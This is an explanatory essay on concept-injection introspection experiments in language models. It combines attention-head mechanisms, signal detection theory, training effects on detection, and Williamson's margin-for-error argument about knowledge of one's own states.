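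In another experiment, Zou and colleagues took the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, and put both into a clean run. All three models named the router heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. Most of the remaining answers were "none" in Qwen and Gemma, but Llama more often named one of the other eight positions.

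Information about the position does not produce a report by itself. When the gate heads had their clean outputs and the router heads had outputs from an injected run, the models still answered "none" in 54% to 76% of injected trials. But the router heads do have some influence on whether the model reports anything. In clean runs with injected gate-head outputs, adding the router heads' injected outputs raised the rate of position reports from 36% to 50% in Qwen and from 43% to 62% in Gemma.

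The researchers also examined what the gate heads respond to. A head's output is a sum of the contents it reads from earlier tokens, weighted by how much attention it pays to each. An injection can change the contents, the weights or both:

change in output = (change in contents × new weights) + (old contents × change in weights)

Removing the first term lowered correct answers from 48.3% to 4.4% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 13.9% in Gemma. Removing the second lowered them only to 38.8% in Qwen and 74.1% in Gemma, so the gate heads in these two models respond mainly to changed contents. In Llama, removing the first term lowered correct answers only from 69.3% to 54.3%, which means much of the information in that model must take another route.

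### Why the two accounts disagree about attention

Macar and colleagues found no attention head that was critical for detection, whereas Zou and colleagues based their whole account on heads. Much of this difference comes from the tasks they used. In the standard yes-or-no experiment, the injection covers the question and the reply, so the vector is already present at the token where the model forms its answer. In the localization task, the researchers alter one word in a list and the answer forms at a later token, which the disturbance can reach only through attention. Rubin and colleagues confirmed this in a similar task with OLMo 3 32B. When they blocked all attention from later tokens to the altered sentence, the injection's effect on those tokens disappeared.

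The injections also differed in layer and relative size. In Gemma-3-27B, the vector was added at layer 37 of 62 and was about a third as long as the activation there. In the three smaller models, it was added at layer 0 or layer 3 and was three to six times as long as the activation. An early injection leaves many more layers in which attention can pass the disturbance along.

Patching one component at a time can miss heads that do the same job. Macar and colleagues replaced one attention layer at a time, so the other layers could still carry the signal. Zou and colleagues changed 32 heads across several layers together. In their task, the chosen heads clearly outperformed randomly chosen ones only in groups of more than 16. If Gemma-3-27B has a similar group of overlapping heads, replacing a single layer might have almost no effect.

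Macar and colleagues also checked individual heads, but with a narrower test. For the 50 heads that seemed most influential, they measured whether each head's output made it easier to tell the concepts that Gemma detects from those it misses, and none did. However, a head that carried the signal equally well for every concept would fail this test even if detection depended on it. Their chain-rule method did find contributions from attention, especially in layers 39 and 61, and they describe attention's role as unclear.

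A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a related case in Qwen3-8B, whose refusals of harmful requests depend on a single attention head that contributes less than 1% of the measured direct effect on the answer. That head is inactive until the model receives harmful content, whereas Gemma's gate features are active until an injection reduces their activity.

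The two groups also use the word "gate" differently. A gate feature in Gemma-3-27B promotes "no" and becomes less active when a concept is injected. A gate head is any head whose output changes the report rate when swapped. Swapping these heads does not show whether they normally promote "none" or whether an injection makes them promote a report.

The two mechanisms could exist in the same model, with heads carrying the disturbance to the last token and MLP features there weakening the default "no". Zou and colleagues did not study MLPs, so their results leave this open. One test would be to keep the yes-or-no question in Gemma-3-27B but stop the injection before the question begins. Attention would then have to carry the signal to the answer, and replacing groups of heads should lower detection much more than it does in the standard experiment.

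## Signals that are present in the model but absent from its answer

When a model denies an injection, it may have failed to register the added vector, or it may have registered the vector and still answered "no". The second can happen in Gemma-3-27B, which answers "no" by default, because an injection can weaken the gate features without changing the answer. The miss rate measures how small a disturbance the model can detect in the first case, and how strongly it is biased toward answering "no" in the second.

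### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separates these two. On each trial, the observer has some amount of internal evidence that a signal is present. The amount varies from trial to trial, with or without a signal, and the observer says yes whenever it exceeds a cutoff. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the theory to language models that must decide whether using a tool is warranted. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence with a signal and without one, in units of the spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages:

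d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

A hit is a "yes" on an injection trial. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. A positive c means the observer says yes only when the evidence is strong.

The four invented observers below are equally sensitive, with a d′ of 2.

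| Criterion | Hits | False alarms | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 16% | 0.13% | 2 |
| Strict | 50% | 2.3% | 1 |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 0 |
| Lenient | 98% | 50% | −1 |

The very strict observer seems almost unable to notice signals and would usually raise no false alarms in 100 control trials. Those figures are close to Lindsey's for Claude Opus 4.1, which passed about 20% of injection trials and raised no false alarms in 100 controls.

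Opus does not necessarily have a d′ of 2, because a false-alarm rate of exactly zero makes z minus infinity and d′ infinite. Researchers usually avoid this with a small correction. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), for example, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to the number of trials. With 10 passes in 50 injection trials and no false alarms in 100 controls, the corrected d′ for Opus is about 1.8. With no false alarms in 1,000 controls, it would be about 2.5, even though the model would have behaved in the same way. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, which 100 clean controls cannot exclude, d′ would be only about 1.0, so the data give a rough lower bound on sensitivity but no upper bound.

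The criterion is easier to estimate. It is about 1.4 if the false-alarm rate is 3% and higher in the other cases, so Opus is strict under all of these assumptions. The 20% hit rate counts only trials where the model also named the right concept, so the rate of detection without naming may be somewhat higher. But strictness alone does not show that the model has many detections it does not report. With a d′ of 1, a neutral criterion would raise hits to 69% and false alarms to 31%, which is not very good detection.

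Comparisons of d′ between models are also unreliable when hit or false-alarm rates are near 0% or 100%. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in a test of whether models can tell what they imagined from what they were given. Almost every model had a hit rate near 100%, so differences in d′ reflected only their false alarms. In concept injection, false-alarm rates are near zero instead, so differences in d′ reflect only the hits. A model that reports more injections then appears more sensitive, even if it is merely less strict about when it reports one.

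Pooling concepts is also a problem because the formulas assume that every injection adds about the same amount of evidence, but Gemma detects some concepts almost always and others never. If some vectors left no usable trace, a more lenient criterion would increase reports of them no faster than it increased false alarms. Determining whether a missed concept left no usable trace or left one that the model didn't report requires evidence from inside the model, or a change that makes the model more likely to answer yes.

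### Denials with a yes underneath

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They injected a concept vector into layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first part of the conversation, including a scripted reply. Then they removed the vector, asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and began its answer with "The answer is". Any report therefore had to draw on traces that attention could retrieve from the earlier tokens. They measured the probability of "yes" as the next word rather than sampling answers, and averaged it over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector.

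With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so sampled answers would have been almost all denials. The researchers then read the same probability from the activations at intermediate layers. Trials with and without an injection began to differ at about layer 48. The gap was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability approached 100% under injection, and the gap shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. The same rise and fall appeared with every type of prompt.

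vgel's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier blog post on the same model, gives a reason not to treat every intermediate "yes" as a detection. The probability of "yes" rose in two stages. The first, in layers 46 to 52, occurred only with strong injections and a long prompt about introspection. The second, from layer 52 to about layer 61, also occurred when the injection was a quarter as strong and, to a lesser extent, when there was none. This makes the hidden signal for a weak injection harder to distinguish from what the model does without one. The final layers then lowered the probability of "yes" in every condition, so they seem to make "yes" less likely in general, much as a strict criterion would.

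Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B also lean towards "yes" at intermediate layers in trials that end in a denial. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the ratio of yes to no in these trials was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in control trials, then fell in the late layers.

A thousandfold increase in the ratio of "yes" to "no" can still leave "no" far more likely. If the ratio is one to a million without an injection, for example, the increase raises it only to one to a thousand. These trials therefore show that the injection moved the models towards a report, but not necessarily that any layer had settled on one. The evidence that a layer did so is stronger for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, because "yes" became the likelier answer before the final layers reversed it.

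These layers can also contain information about which concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They measured the result in bits of mutual information, where 0 means that the answer is unrelated to the injected concept and 3.17 means that the answer always reveals the concept. At layer 62, the best prompt gave 1.66 bits. Detection was at chance on the prompts that gave the most information about the concept, so this information can reach the late layers without producing a "yes". Results varied widely by concept. With one prompt, the model picked "programming" in 99.7% of the trials in which it had been injected, but "bread" in only 0.2% of the bread trials.

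It is unclear why the last layers suppress "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, that text it was trained on earlier may make "yes" improbable, or that the model may default to "no" on unfamiliar questions, but they tested none of these explanations. They also acknowledge that their results show concept-specific reports of an intervention but do not establish that the model represents its own state as such.

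### How the prompt moves the answer

Adding a document to the prompt raised the same model's average probability of "yes" under injection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the probability without an injection rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. The document explained how attention gives a model access to its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

A more lenient criterion alone cannot explain this. If d′ had stayed at roughly 0.1, its value with the plain prompt, a hit rate of 39.9% would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 35%. The document must have increased how much an injection affects the answer. But it also lengthened the prompt by several hundred tokens, and the researchers injected the concept into all of them.

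The figures for the "cat" vector in vgel's post help separate the two effects. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the shift in the YES logit minus the NO logit, assuming the model must answer YES or NO.

| Text added to the prompt | Yes, no injection | Yes, "cat" injected | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 0.52% | 1.3 |
| Document on introspection | 0.76% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
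| Same document, wrong location of the injection | 3.3% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| Meaningless filler of equal length | 0.02% | 4.2% | 5.4 |

The post concludes from the 4.2% that length was not the only cause of the improvement. That is right about the answers, but the injection moved the logits at least as far with filler as with the document. This suggests that the longer injection accounts for most of the gain in sensitivity, while the document's content mainly moves the criterion by starting the model closer to "yes", so that an equal shift takes it past 50%. These figures cover only one concept, and the smallest probabilities are too small to measure precisely. The incorrect statement about the location more than halved the shift, so the model's answer evidently depends on the location given in the prompt.

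Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 prompts, combining four ways of describing the intervention with six choices of accompanying text. They scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of control trials answered correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Scores ranged from near chance to 84%. The best prompt asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient and added meaningless filler, without mentioning injected thoughts. The researchers point out that a model might answer that question from the ordinary effect of the concept, without noticing that anyone had tampered with it. A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as a change to the model's weights worked about as well as the accurate description, so the model apparently could not tell what had been done to it.

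The document does not help every model. It reduced Llama-3.3-70B's balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model reported an injection in 97% of the cases without one. The 37.9% and 97% figures imply that it reported an injection in about 73% of the cases with one, so an injection made a report less likely. Qwen2.5-72B improved from 55% to between 79% and 94% with almost any added text.

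Other changes of wording affect more than the criterion. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested seven prompts on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B. One described an injected thought as a strong association, or something on the tip of the model's tongue. Another gave no warning of an injection and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Both produced more false alarms and fewer hits than the standard prompt. A change of criterion alone would move hits and false alarms in the same direction, so these prompts must have made the models worse at telling trials with an injection from trials without one. A skeptical prompt, which falsely stated that only 20% of trials had an injection and told the model to be conservative, still gave moderate detection and no false alarms.

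Some of the models' strictness about saying "yes" may be a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues asked models about tool use, and 18 of the 21 models whose criterion they could estimate well said yes less often than the evidence warranted. The researchers then reversed the question, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake. In 4 of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent strictness came from a preference for answering "no". In standard detection questions, "yes" always means that the model detects an injection. Asking instead whether the model's processing is unaltered would show how many denials come from this preference.

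### How training moves the answer

The base version of Gemma-3-27B readily reports injected thoughts, but it does so about as often without an injection as with one, so its d′ is approximately zero. A stricter criterion for saying yes would have lowered both rates together. Since the finished model separates the two kinds of trial, its later training must have changed more than its readiness to say yes.

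Macar and colleagues traced the change through the published training stages of OLMo-3.1-32B. False alarms remained frequent after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. They fell to nearly zero after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favor the better of two answers. To find out what mattered in the DPO stage, the researchers trained copies of the pre-DPO model in different ways on 5,000 pairs of answers. The first row below shows the pre-DPO model itself. All the results are for injections at layer 25 and strength 4.

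| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Imitation of the preferred answers | −13.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

After DPO, the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate changed from −11.5 points to a positive value. Greater strictness alone could have shrunk the gap towards zero but not made it positive, because at any criterion the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate only if d′ is positive. DPO therefore made the answer depend on the injection in the right direction, as well as making the model stricter. The negative values may be partly due to incoherent replies, which injections make more common and which count as failures to detect.

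Training on preference pairs from any single domain gave a positive difference of 3.8 to 14.9 points, depending on the domain, and the difference remained when any one domain was left out. The effect depended on the contrast between a better and a worse answer rather than on the subject of the pairs. It is therefore unlikely that the model learned detection as a topic, but these results do not show whether the training built the ability or connected an existing signal to the answer.

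Two other interventions on Gemma suggest that much of the signal was already present in the model. Removing the direction associated with refusals made the model report far more weak injections and added only a few false alarms. In the second intervention, the researchers added a learned bias vector, a fixed set of numbers, to the output of one MLP on every trial. They trained the vector on 400 concepts to make the model answer "Yes, I detect an injected thought about" the concept on injection trials and give a plain denial on control trials. On 100 other concepts, the best vector, at layer 29, raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the joint rate by 54.7, with no false alarms.

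The bias vector is identical on every trial, so information about whether there was an injection must come from the rest of the model. If the vector had just pushed every answer towards yes by the same amount, false alarms would have stayed at zero only if the evidence in trials with and without an injection was already far apart. The vector could also have changed how later layers respond to an injection, which would raise sensitivity. Macar and colleagues write that it lowers the threshold for accurate reports. They found the same layers important with and without the vector, which supports the idea that it amplifies what Gemma already does. With the vector, however, the main gate feature contributed less and later features took over part of its role.

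### Training a model to report weak injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to detect and name injected concepts by adjusting a small set of added weights. They used 500 concepts at six strengths from 0.5 to 16, along with control trials, random vectors and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. Before training, the models reported between 0% and 8.1% of injections. After training, they were tested on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% and named 71.2%, while the weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the seven raised a false alarm in the clean control trials. The evaluation plan specified 125 of these trials per model, so each model's true false-alarm rate is probably below about 2.4%.

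Their results for Gemma 2 9B show how detection depends on strength:

| Strength | Detection rate after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 94% |

Rivera and Africa explain the steep rise with a version of signal detection theory. Suppose that the activations at the injection site vary from prompt to prompt in a bell-shaped way, with covariance Σ. The best possible detector then measures how far the activation has moved along the injected vector v, giving less weight to directions in which activations normally vary a lot. Its sensitivity is

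d′ = α√δ, where δ = vᵀΣ⁻¹v

Sensitivity is thus proportional to the injection strength α, and it is higher for vectors that point in directions where the activations normally change little. Suppose the model says yes when the evidence lies more than k spreads above its average without an injection. If Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the inverse of z, then

hit rate = Φ(α√δ − k) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−k)

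The hit rate reaches 50% at α = k/√δ. This detection threshold can be high because the model's criterion is strict (a large k) or because the vector hardly stands out (a small δ), and the hit rate at a single strength is not enough to distinguish the two.

The measured curve is steeper than the formula allows. To fit the rates at strengths 1 and 2, √δ must be about 1.4 and k about 1.25. The formula then predicts a detection rate of 29% at strength 0.5 and false alarms in roughly 10% of controls, but both measured rates were zero. Pooling concepts with different values of δ cannot explain the steepness, because it should have made the curve flatter. The evidence the trained model uses seems to grow more than proportionally with strength, at least for weak injections.

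The trained model reported none of the injections at strength 0.5, even though its training included injections that weak and rewarded it for reporting them. Its misses are therefore more likely than an untrained model's denials to be cases where the injection never registered. However, the training also rewarded "no" on control trials, which may have left the model with a strict criterion for reporting an injection.

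High scores after training do not show that the original models had noticed the injections. Training produced a fairly specific detector. It found 89% of vectors made by the method used in training, but only 1% of equally long vectors that principal component analysis extracted for the same purpose, which pointed in quite different directions. Rivera and Africa found that the untrained Gemma already carried the injected vector to its last layers in a predictable way. Training seems to have redirected this existing signal in a direction that leads to a "yes". The untrained model therefore had information that training could use, which is a weaker claim than that it had detected the injection and denied it.

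### Information that the answer does not use

Ferrara tested whether eight open models with up to about 15 billion parameters could report changes to their own activations, and found no such ability in more than 78,000 measurements. In each trial, he changed a model's activations or left them alone, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. He scored the reports by AUROC, the probability that a report from an altered trial gives more evidence of a change than one from an unaltered trial, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.5007 over the 11,216 pairs of trials in the largest set, and Ferrara used a statistical test to put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

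The activations nevertheless contained information about whether a trial had been altered. Ferrara trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to tell altered trials from unaltered ones. At the altered layer, the probes were right 95.8% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. A few layers later, they made no errors on the 48 test cases in either model.

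These two models also supplied all the pairs in the largest set. In a smaller set of trials, Qwen always reported that nothing had changed, while Mistral reported a change in 94.9% of altered trials and 89.5% of unaltered ones. When a model always answers no, hits and false alarms are both zero. The usual correction then gives a d′ of about zero, but the answers are compatible with any sensitivity, provided the criterion is strict enough. Qwen's stated confidence suggests that it had some sensitivity. When Ferrara altered the activations, Qwen's average confidence in its denial fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.5.

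Ferrara's method can show when a model detects alterations well. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B that he trained to report one type of alteration answered all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials correctly. Its d′ of 5.15 is the value that this kind of correction gives for a perfect score on that many trials.

The null result is evidence against a general ability of small open models to report changes to their own activations, but it is weaker evidence about concept injection. Ferrara set activations to zero, rescaled them, added noise to them or replaced them with others, and these changes may not resemble adding a concept vector at a suitable layer and strength. He also required answers in a fixed data format, and a rigid format is known to suppress detection in Gemma-3-27B.

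Rubin and colleagues compare a probe with the model's own answer in their localization task. They injected a vector, four times as long as a typical activation, into one of nine sentences at layer 0 of OLMo 3 32B, and the model had to name the altered sentence. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe at layer 24 identified the sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model identified it in 11.1%, the rate for guessing. In the released base model, the probe was right in 99.1% of trials and the model in 89.6%. A strict criterion for reporting an injection cannot explain the early gap, because the model could not answer "no"; it had not yet learned to use the information for this answer.

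A successful probe is weak evidence that a model has noticed anything. Rubin and colleagues trained their probe on 288 labeled trials at a time, whereas the model was given no examples. Even when the network's weights were still random, the probe was right in 37.2% of trials. Its accuracy was lower for weaker injections, at 18.3% for strength 1, but training the network on 8.4 billion tokens raised that figure to 76.9%. A network with random weights can't understand the question or deny anything, but its layers still pass the disturbance along, and a probe can learn to recognize the result.

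The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's also depends on the layer where the injection is made. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 of the released model, keeping the same relative strength, the model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. The probe's accuracy fell less, from 99.1% to 83.1%. Some of the location information became harder to read, but most of the model's additional errors came on trials where a simple classifier could still recover the answer.

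## What margin-for-error principles predict about misreports

A model that misses a weak injection may be in the same position as any other observer with a limited ability to discriminate. In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson (2000) argues that people sometimes cannot know what state they are in, even when that state is a feeling to which they are paying full attention. He relies on a margin-for-error principle, under which a person knows that a condition holds only if it also holds in all sufficiently similar cases. Applied to concept injection, the principle seems to predict that false reports will cluster around the detection threshold, where trials that get a "yes" most resemble those that get a "no". But this prediction needs several further assumptions, and one of them does not fit the standard question about injected thoughts.

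### Slowly ceasing to feel cold

Williamson calls a condition luminous if, whenever it holds, one is in a position to know that it holds. Someone is in a position to know something if no obstacle prevents it, so that they will know it if they do what they can to find out. Pain is the usual example, since it is hard to see how somebody could be in pain and be unable to find out. A condition can be luminous even if people cannot always tell when it does not hold. Being awake, for instance, could be luminous even if people who are asleep cannot tell that they are not awake.

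His argument against luminosity uses a person who feels freezing cold at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she considers how cold she feels. The change is so slow that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. Let C(i) mean that she feels cold at millisecond i, and K(i) that she knows at millisecond i that she feels cold. There are four premises:

1. C(0): she feels cold at dawn.
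2. Not C(n): she does not feel cold at noon.
3. Luminosity: if C(i), then K(i).
4. Margin for error: if K(i), then C(i + 1).

The third premise says "knows" rather than "is in a position to know" because she is already doing all she can to settle the question. Premises 3 and 4 then produce a chain:

C(0) → K(0) → C(1) → K(1) → … → C(n)

If dawn is six hours before noon, the chain has 21.6 million steps, and it ends by contradicting premise 2. The first two premises just describe the morning, so either luminosity or the margin-for-error principle must be false. Williamson keeps the margin-for-error principle and concludes that at some moment she feels cold without being in a position to know it.

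He supports the margin premise by appealing to reliability. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must be fairly confident of it, and on a reliable basis. A millisecond later she is almost as confident, on almost the same basis. If by then she no longer felt cold, her later confidence would be misplaced, and her earlier confidence would have been too close to a mistake to count as knowledge.

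The chain resembles the ancient paradox in which removing one hair at a time never makes anyone bald. Williamson replies that an exact cut-off for "bald" makes one step of that paradox plainly false, whereas the margin premise remains plausible even with an exact cut-off for "feels cold", because it depends on the person's limited ability to tell her sensations apart. The premise also causes no contradiction once luminosity is dropped. If she feels cold up to millisecond 100 and knows it only up to millisecond 90, premises 1, 2 and 4 are all true.

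### Feelings that depend on beliefs about them

Most critics accept that knowledge has to be safe from error, in the sense that one could not easily have held the same belief falsely. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, points out that this is a weaker requirement than the margin for error:

- Safety: one knows C only if C holds in every similar case *in which one believes C*.
- Margin for error: one knows C only if C holds in every similar case.

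Suppose the person stops believing that she feels cold at the moment she stops feeling cold. Each of her beliefs is then true, as are those she holds at neighboring moments, so her beliefs satisfy safety all morning. But the margin premise fails at the last moment she feels cold.

Such perfect timing would be a coincidence if she were judging the temperature outside. But many philosophers think that feelings and beliefs about them have a constitutive connection, meaning that believing one feels cold is part of what it is to feel cold, at least for someone who is considering the question. If so, the timing would not be a coincidence. Berker objects that Williamson has to assume there is no such connection, which no defender of luminosity would grant. He does not claim to have shown that the connection exists.

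In *Luminous Margins*, Weatherson (2004) describes how the connection might work by imagining a Mr Davis, in whom a single brain state is both the feeling of cold and the belief that he feels cold. When the feeling ends, the belief ends with it, so he cannot hold this belief falsely. Weatherson calls such states self-presenting. He also gives an independent reason for preferring the weaker requirement. If Mr Davis guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438, what he believes is true in every possible case, yet he does not know it, because he could as easily have guessed 338. On this view, knowledge depends on whether the belief could have gone wrong, and a self-presenting belief could not.

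Williamson anticipates this and replies that confidence fades gradually. Even if a person stops believing she feels cold exactly when the feeling ends, just afterwards she is still almost confident enough to believe, falsely, that she feels cold. Berker answers with an example that measures felt cold in an invented unit, the freezon. The person's feeling falls steadily from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon, her confidence falls with it, and she stops believing she feels cold at the moment she no longer does. Her beliefs seem as reliable as they could be, and Berker finds it absurd to deny that the last of them is knowledge.

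Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, defends Williamson on both fronts. She argues that if there is no constitutive connection, the margin premise follows from safety plus the modest psychological assumption that someone who believes a thing in one situation has some disposition to believe it in very similar situations. For example, someone who thinks a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles would tend to think the same of a jar of 999. So even if the person on the cold morning stops believing she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold, she could easily have kept believing it for another millisecond, which is enough to make her last true belief unsafe.

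If there is a constitutive connection, Srinivasan needs the stronger requirement about confidence, which she defends with the example of Henrietta, who watches glasses drain. Henrietta believes that a glass is at least half empty exactly when it is. Belief takes 80% confidence, and just before the halfway point she is already at 79%, so she would sometimes act as if the glass were at least half empty when it isn't. Srinivasan concludes that Henrietta's belief a moment later, though true, is not knowledge. It could be knowledge only if her confidence jumped suddenly at the exact boundary, and human confidence doesn't do that. Srinivasan concedes that a creature whose confidence did jump this way could be luminous, and that philosophers who think self-knowledge differs in kind from other knowledge can still resist her argument.

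The debate is still open. Vanrie (2020), in *Some Problems with the Anti-Luminosity-Argument*, maintains that nobody, including Srinivasan, has yet produced a working version of the argument. *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (2025) proposes that confidence and belief may be constitutively connected, which would protect at least the luminosity of belief. However, much of the dispute is about a person's own states, and an injection is not obviously a state of that kind.

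### A state that somebody else imposes

In a concept-injection experiment, the researcher sets the strength before the model answers, so whether she added a vector does not depend on what the model believes about it. This makes the condition "there was an injection" more like the temperature outside than like feeling cold, even though the vector is inside the model. Berker says that few would doubt Williamson's argument when it is applied to outside temperature, because an exact match between belief and fact would be luck in that case. Weatherson likewise accepts the argument for any state that is not self-presenting, such as knowing where to buy the best Guinness. The main objection to the argument therefore does not apply to injection.

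The objection that a model's opinion can help make its report true may have some force for two related conditions. The first is thinking about bread. A bread vector may cause the model to think about bread, in whatever sense a language model thinks, and perhaps thinking about bread partly consists in representing oneself as doing so. The second is detection. A model that has detected nothing answers Lindsey's question truthfully by saying no, and whether it detects something could well depend in part on what it is disposed to say. But researchers score a "no" as a miss if an injection took place, and the model's opinion cannot make its answer correct by that standard.

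Johnson's objection to Williamson's argument also doesn't seem to apply to reports of injections. In *Disjunctive Luminosity* (2021), Johnson argues that Williamson relies on a version of safety that refers to the basis of a belief, whereas basic self-knowledge seems to have no separate basis. These reports do appear to have one, in the signals that later layers derive from the added vector.

Srinivasan's assumption about similar situations is nearly true by construction for a network such as Gemma-3-27B, because the network computes its probability of "yes" as a continuous function of its activations. A small enough change in strength changes that probability arbitrarily little, so confidence cannot jump suddenly at the boundary. It could still rise steeply, but the problem would remain because the argument can use even smaller steps.

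The same argument applies to strengths instead of times, if we treat the model's "yes" as a belief. Consider a series of injections whose strength falls from 4 to zero in steps of 0.001. Suppose the model always knows when there is an injection, and that it can know this only if there would still be an injection one step lower. Then there would be an injection at strength zero, which is impossible. So if knowledge requires even this small margin, some injections are too weak for the model to know about, however well it attends to its own activations.

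Researchers can study this limit more easily in a model than in a person. Williamson considers a physiological test for feeling cold and concludes that nobody could calibrate it perfectly. From the clear cases, a scientist can learn which readings go with knowing that one feels cold. But some other readings go with feeling cold without being in a position to know it, and the scientist can't tell which those are. With an injection, researchers have a record of the strength before the model responds, so they can count the cases that the model was unable to report.

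### From not knowing to answering wrongly

Margin-for-error principles alone do not predict any false reports. Williamson's subject begins the morning with a firm yes, then grows hesitant, then says "It's hard to say", and later gives a hesitant and finally a firm no. If she answered yes or no only when she knew, she would say nothing false during the long period when she didn't know. A model that could answer "I can't tell" might do the same.

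Getting from a limit on knowledge to errors that cluster at a boundary takes three further premises:

- The observer has to give a definite answer.
- Its internal signal is noisy, so that the same case can get a "yes" on one occasion and a "no" on another.
- Its criterion for saying yes lies near the point where the true answer switches.

The first premise is approximately true of the standard experiment. A model may hedge, but the grader records either a report or no report, so a hedged reply usually counts as one or the other.

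The second also holds, even though a language model computes the same logits every time for a fixed text and a fixed injection. Sampling the next word acts as noise, because it is equivalent to adding a random number from a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution to the difference between the YES and NO logits and answering "yes" whenever the total is above zero. Differences in the wording or numbering of trials add more noise. Without any noise, a model would give one answer below its criterion and the other above it, so it would err on every trial between the criterion and the true boundary and nowhere else.

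The third premise fails. It is easy to overlook because two different boundaries can look like the edge of the same thing.

### Two boundaries

The sentence "there was an injection" is true at any strength above zero, but the detection threshold is some way above zero. Every "no" at a strength between the two is false, including at strengths far below the threshold.

Signal detection theory gives the size of the effect. Suppose that the internal signal has a variance of 1 and a mean μ, which is zero without an injection and rises with strength, and that the criterion is 2.75. With Φ again the cumulative normal curve, the rates are

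false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(2.75) ≈ 0.3%

miss rate = Φ(2.75 − μ)

The table gives the results of these formulas for six mean signals. It also shows how the same answers score against a second question (whether the mean signal is above 2.75) and gives the probability that two answers at the same setting disagree.

| Mean signal | Answers "yes" | Wrong about "was there an injection?" | Wrong about "is it above 2.75?" | Two answers disagree |
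|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 4% | 96% | 4% | 8% |
| 2 | 23% | 77% | 23% | 35% |
| 2.75 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 11% | 11% | 19% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

On the question about an injection, the miss rate falls from nearly 100% for the weakest injections to 50% at the threshold, with no special change there, and keeps falling above it. The weakest injections are missed most often because their signal is almost the same as on a control trial and gets almost the same answer. This pattern does not depend on bell-shaped noise. If stronger injections make a "yes" more likely, the miss rate must be highest for the weakest injections, and it must approach 100% minus the false-alarm rate as the strength approaches zero.

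For the question about 2.75, errors do peak at the boundary, as the simple reading of the margin principle suggests. When an injection has a mean signal of 1, clearly below 2.75, the model's "no" is right 96% of the time, while the same "no" to the other question is wrong 96% of the time. The model behaves identically in both columns, and only the fact that makes its answer true or false differs.

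The two questions would also differ in where errors fall if a researcher tested strengths spread evenly from zero to well above the threshold. For the question about an injection, about 86% of the misses would fall below the threshold, and only 36% within one unit of it on either side. The range from 0 to 1 would contain as many misses as this band around the threshold, despite being half as wide. For the question about 2.75, about 79% of the errors would fall within one unit of the boundary.

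Errors about whether there was an injection would cluster near their own true boundary, at zero, only if the criterion were moved there. The miss rate would then be 16% at a mean signal of 1 and 2% at a mean signal of 2, but the model would also report an injection in half of all control trials. Ordinary chat models almost never report an injection in control trials, so their criterion must be well above zero, and the third premise cannot hold for them.

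#### Where answers are least consistent

Inconsistency peaks near the threshold. If p is the probability of "yes" at some setting, the variance of the answer is p(1 − p), and two independent answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Both are greatest when p is 50%. In the example, this happens exactly at the threshold, where asking twice gives conflicting answers half the time. At a mean signal of 1, the model answers consistently but misses nearly every injection.

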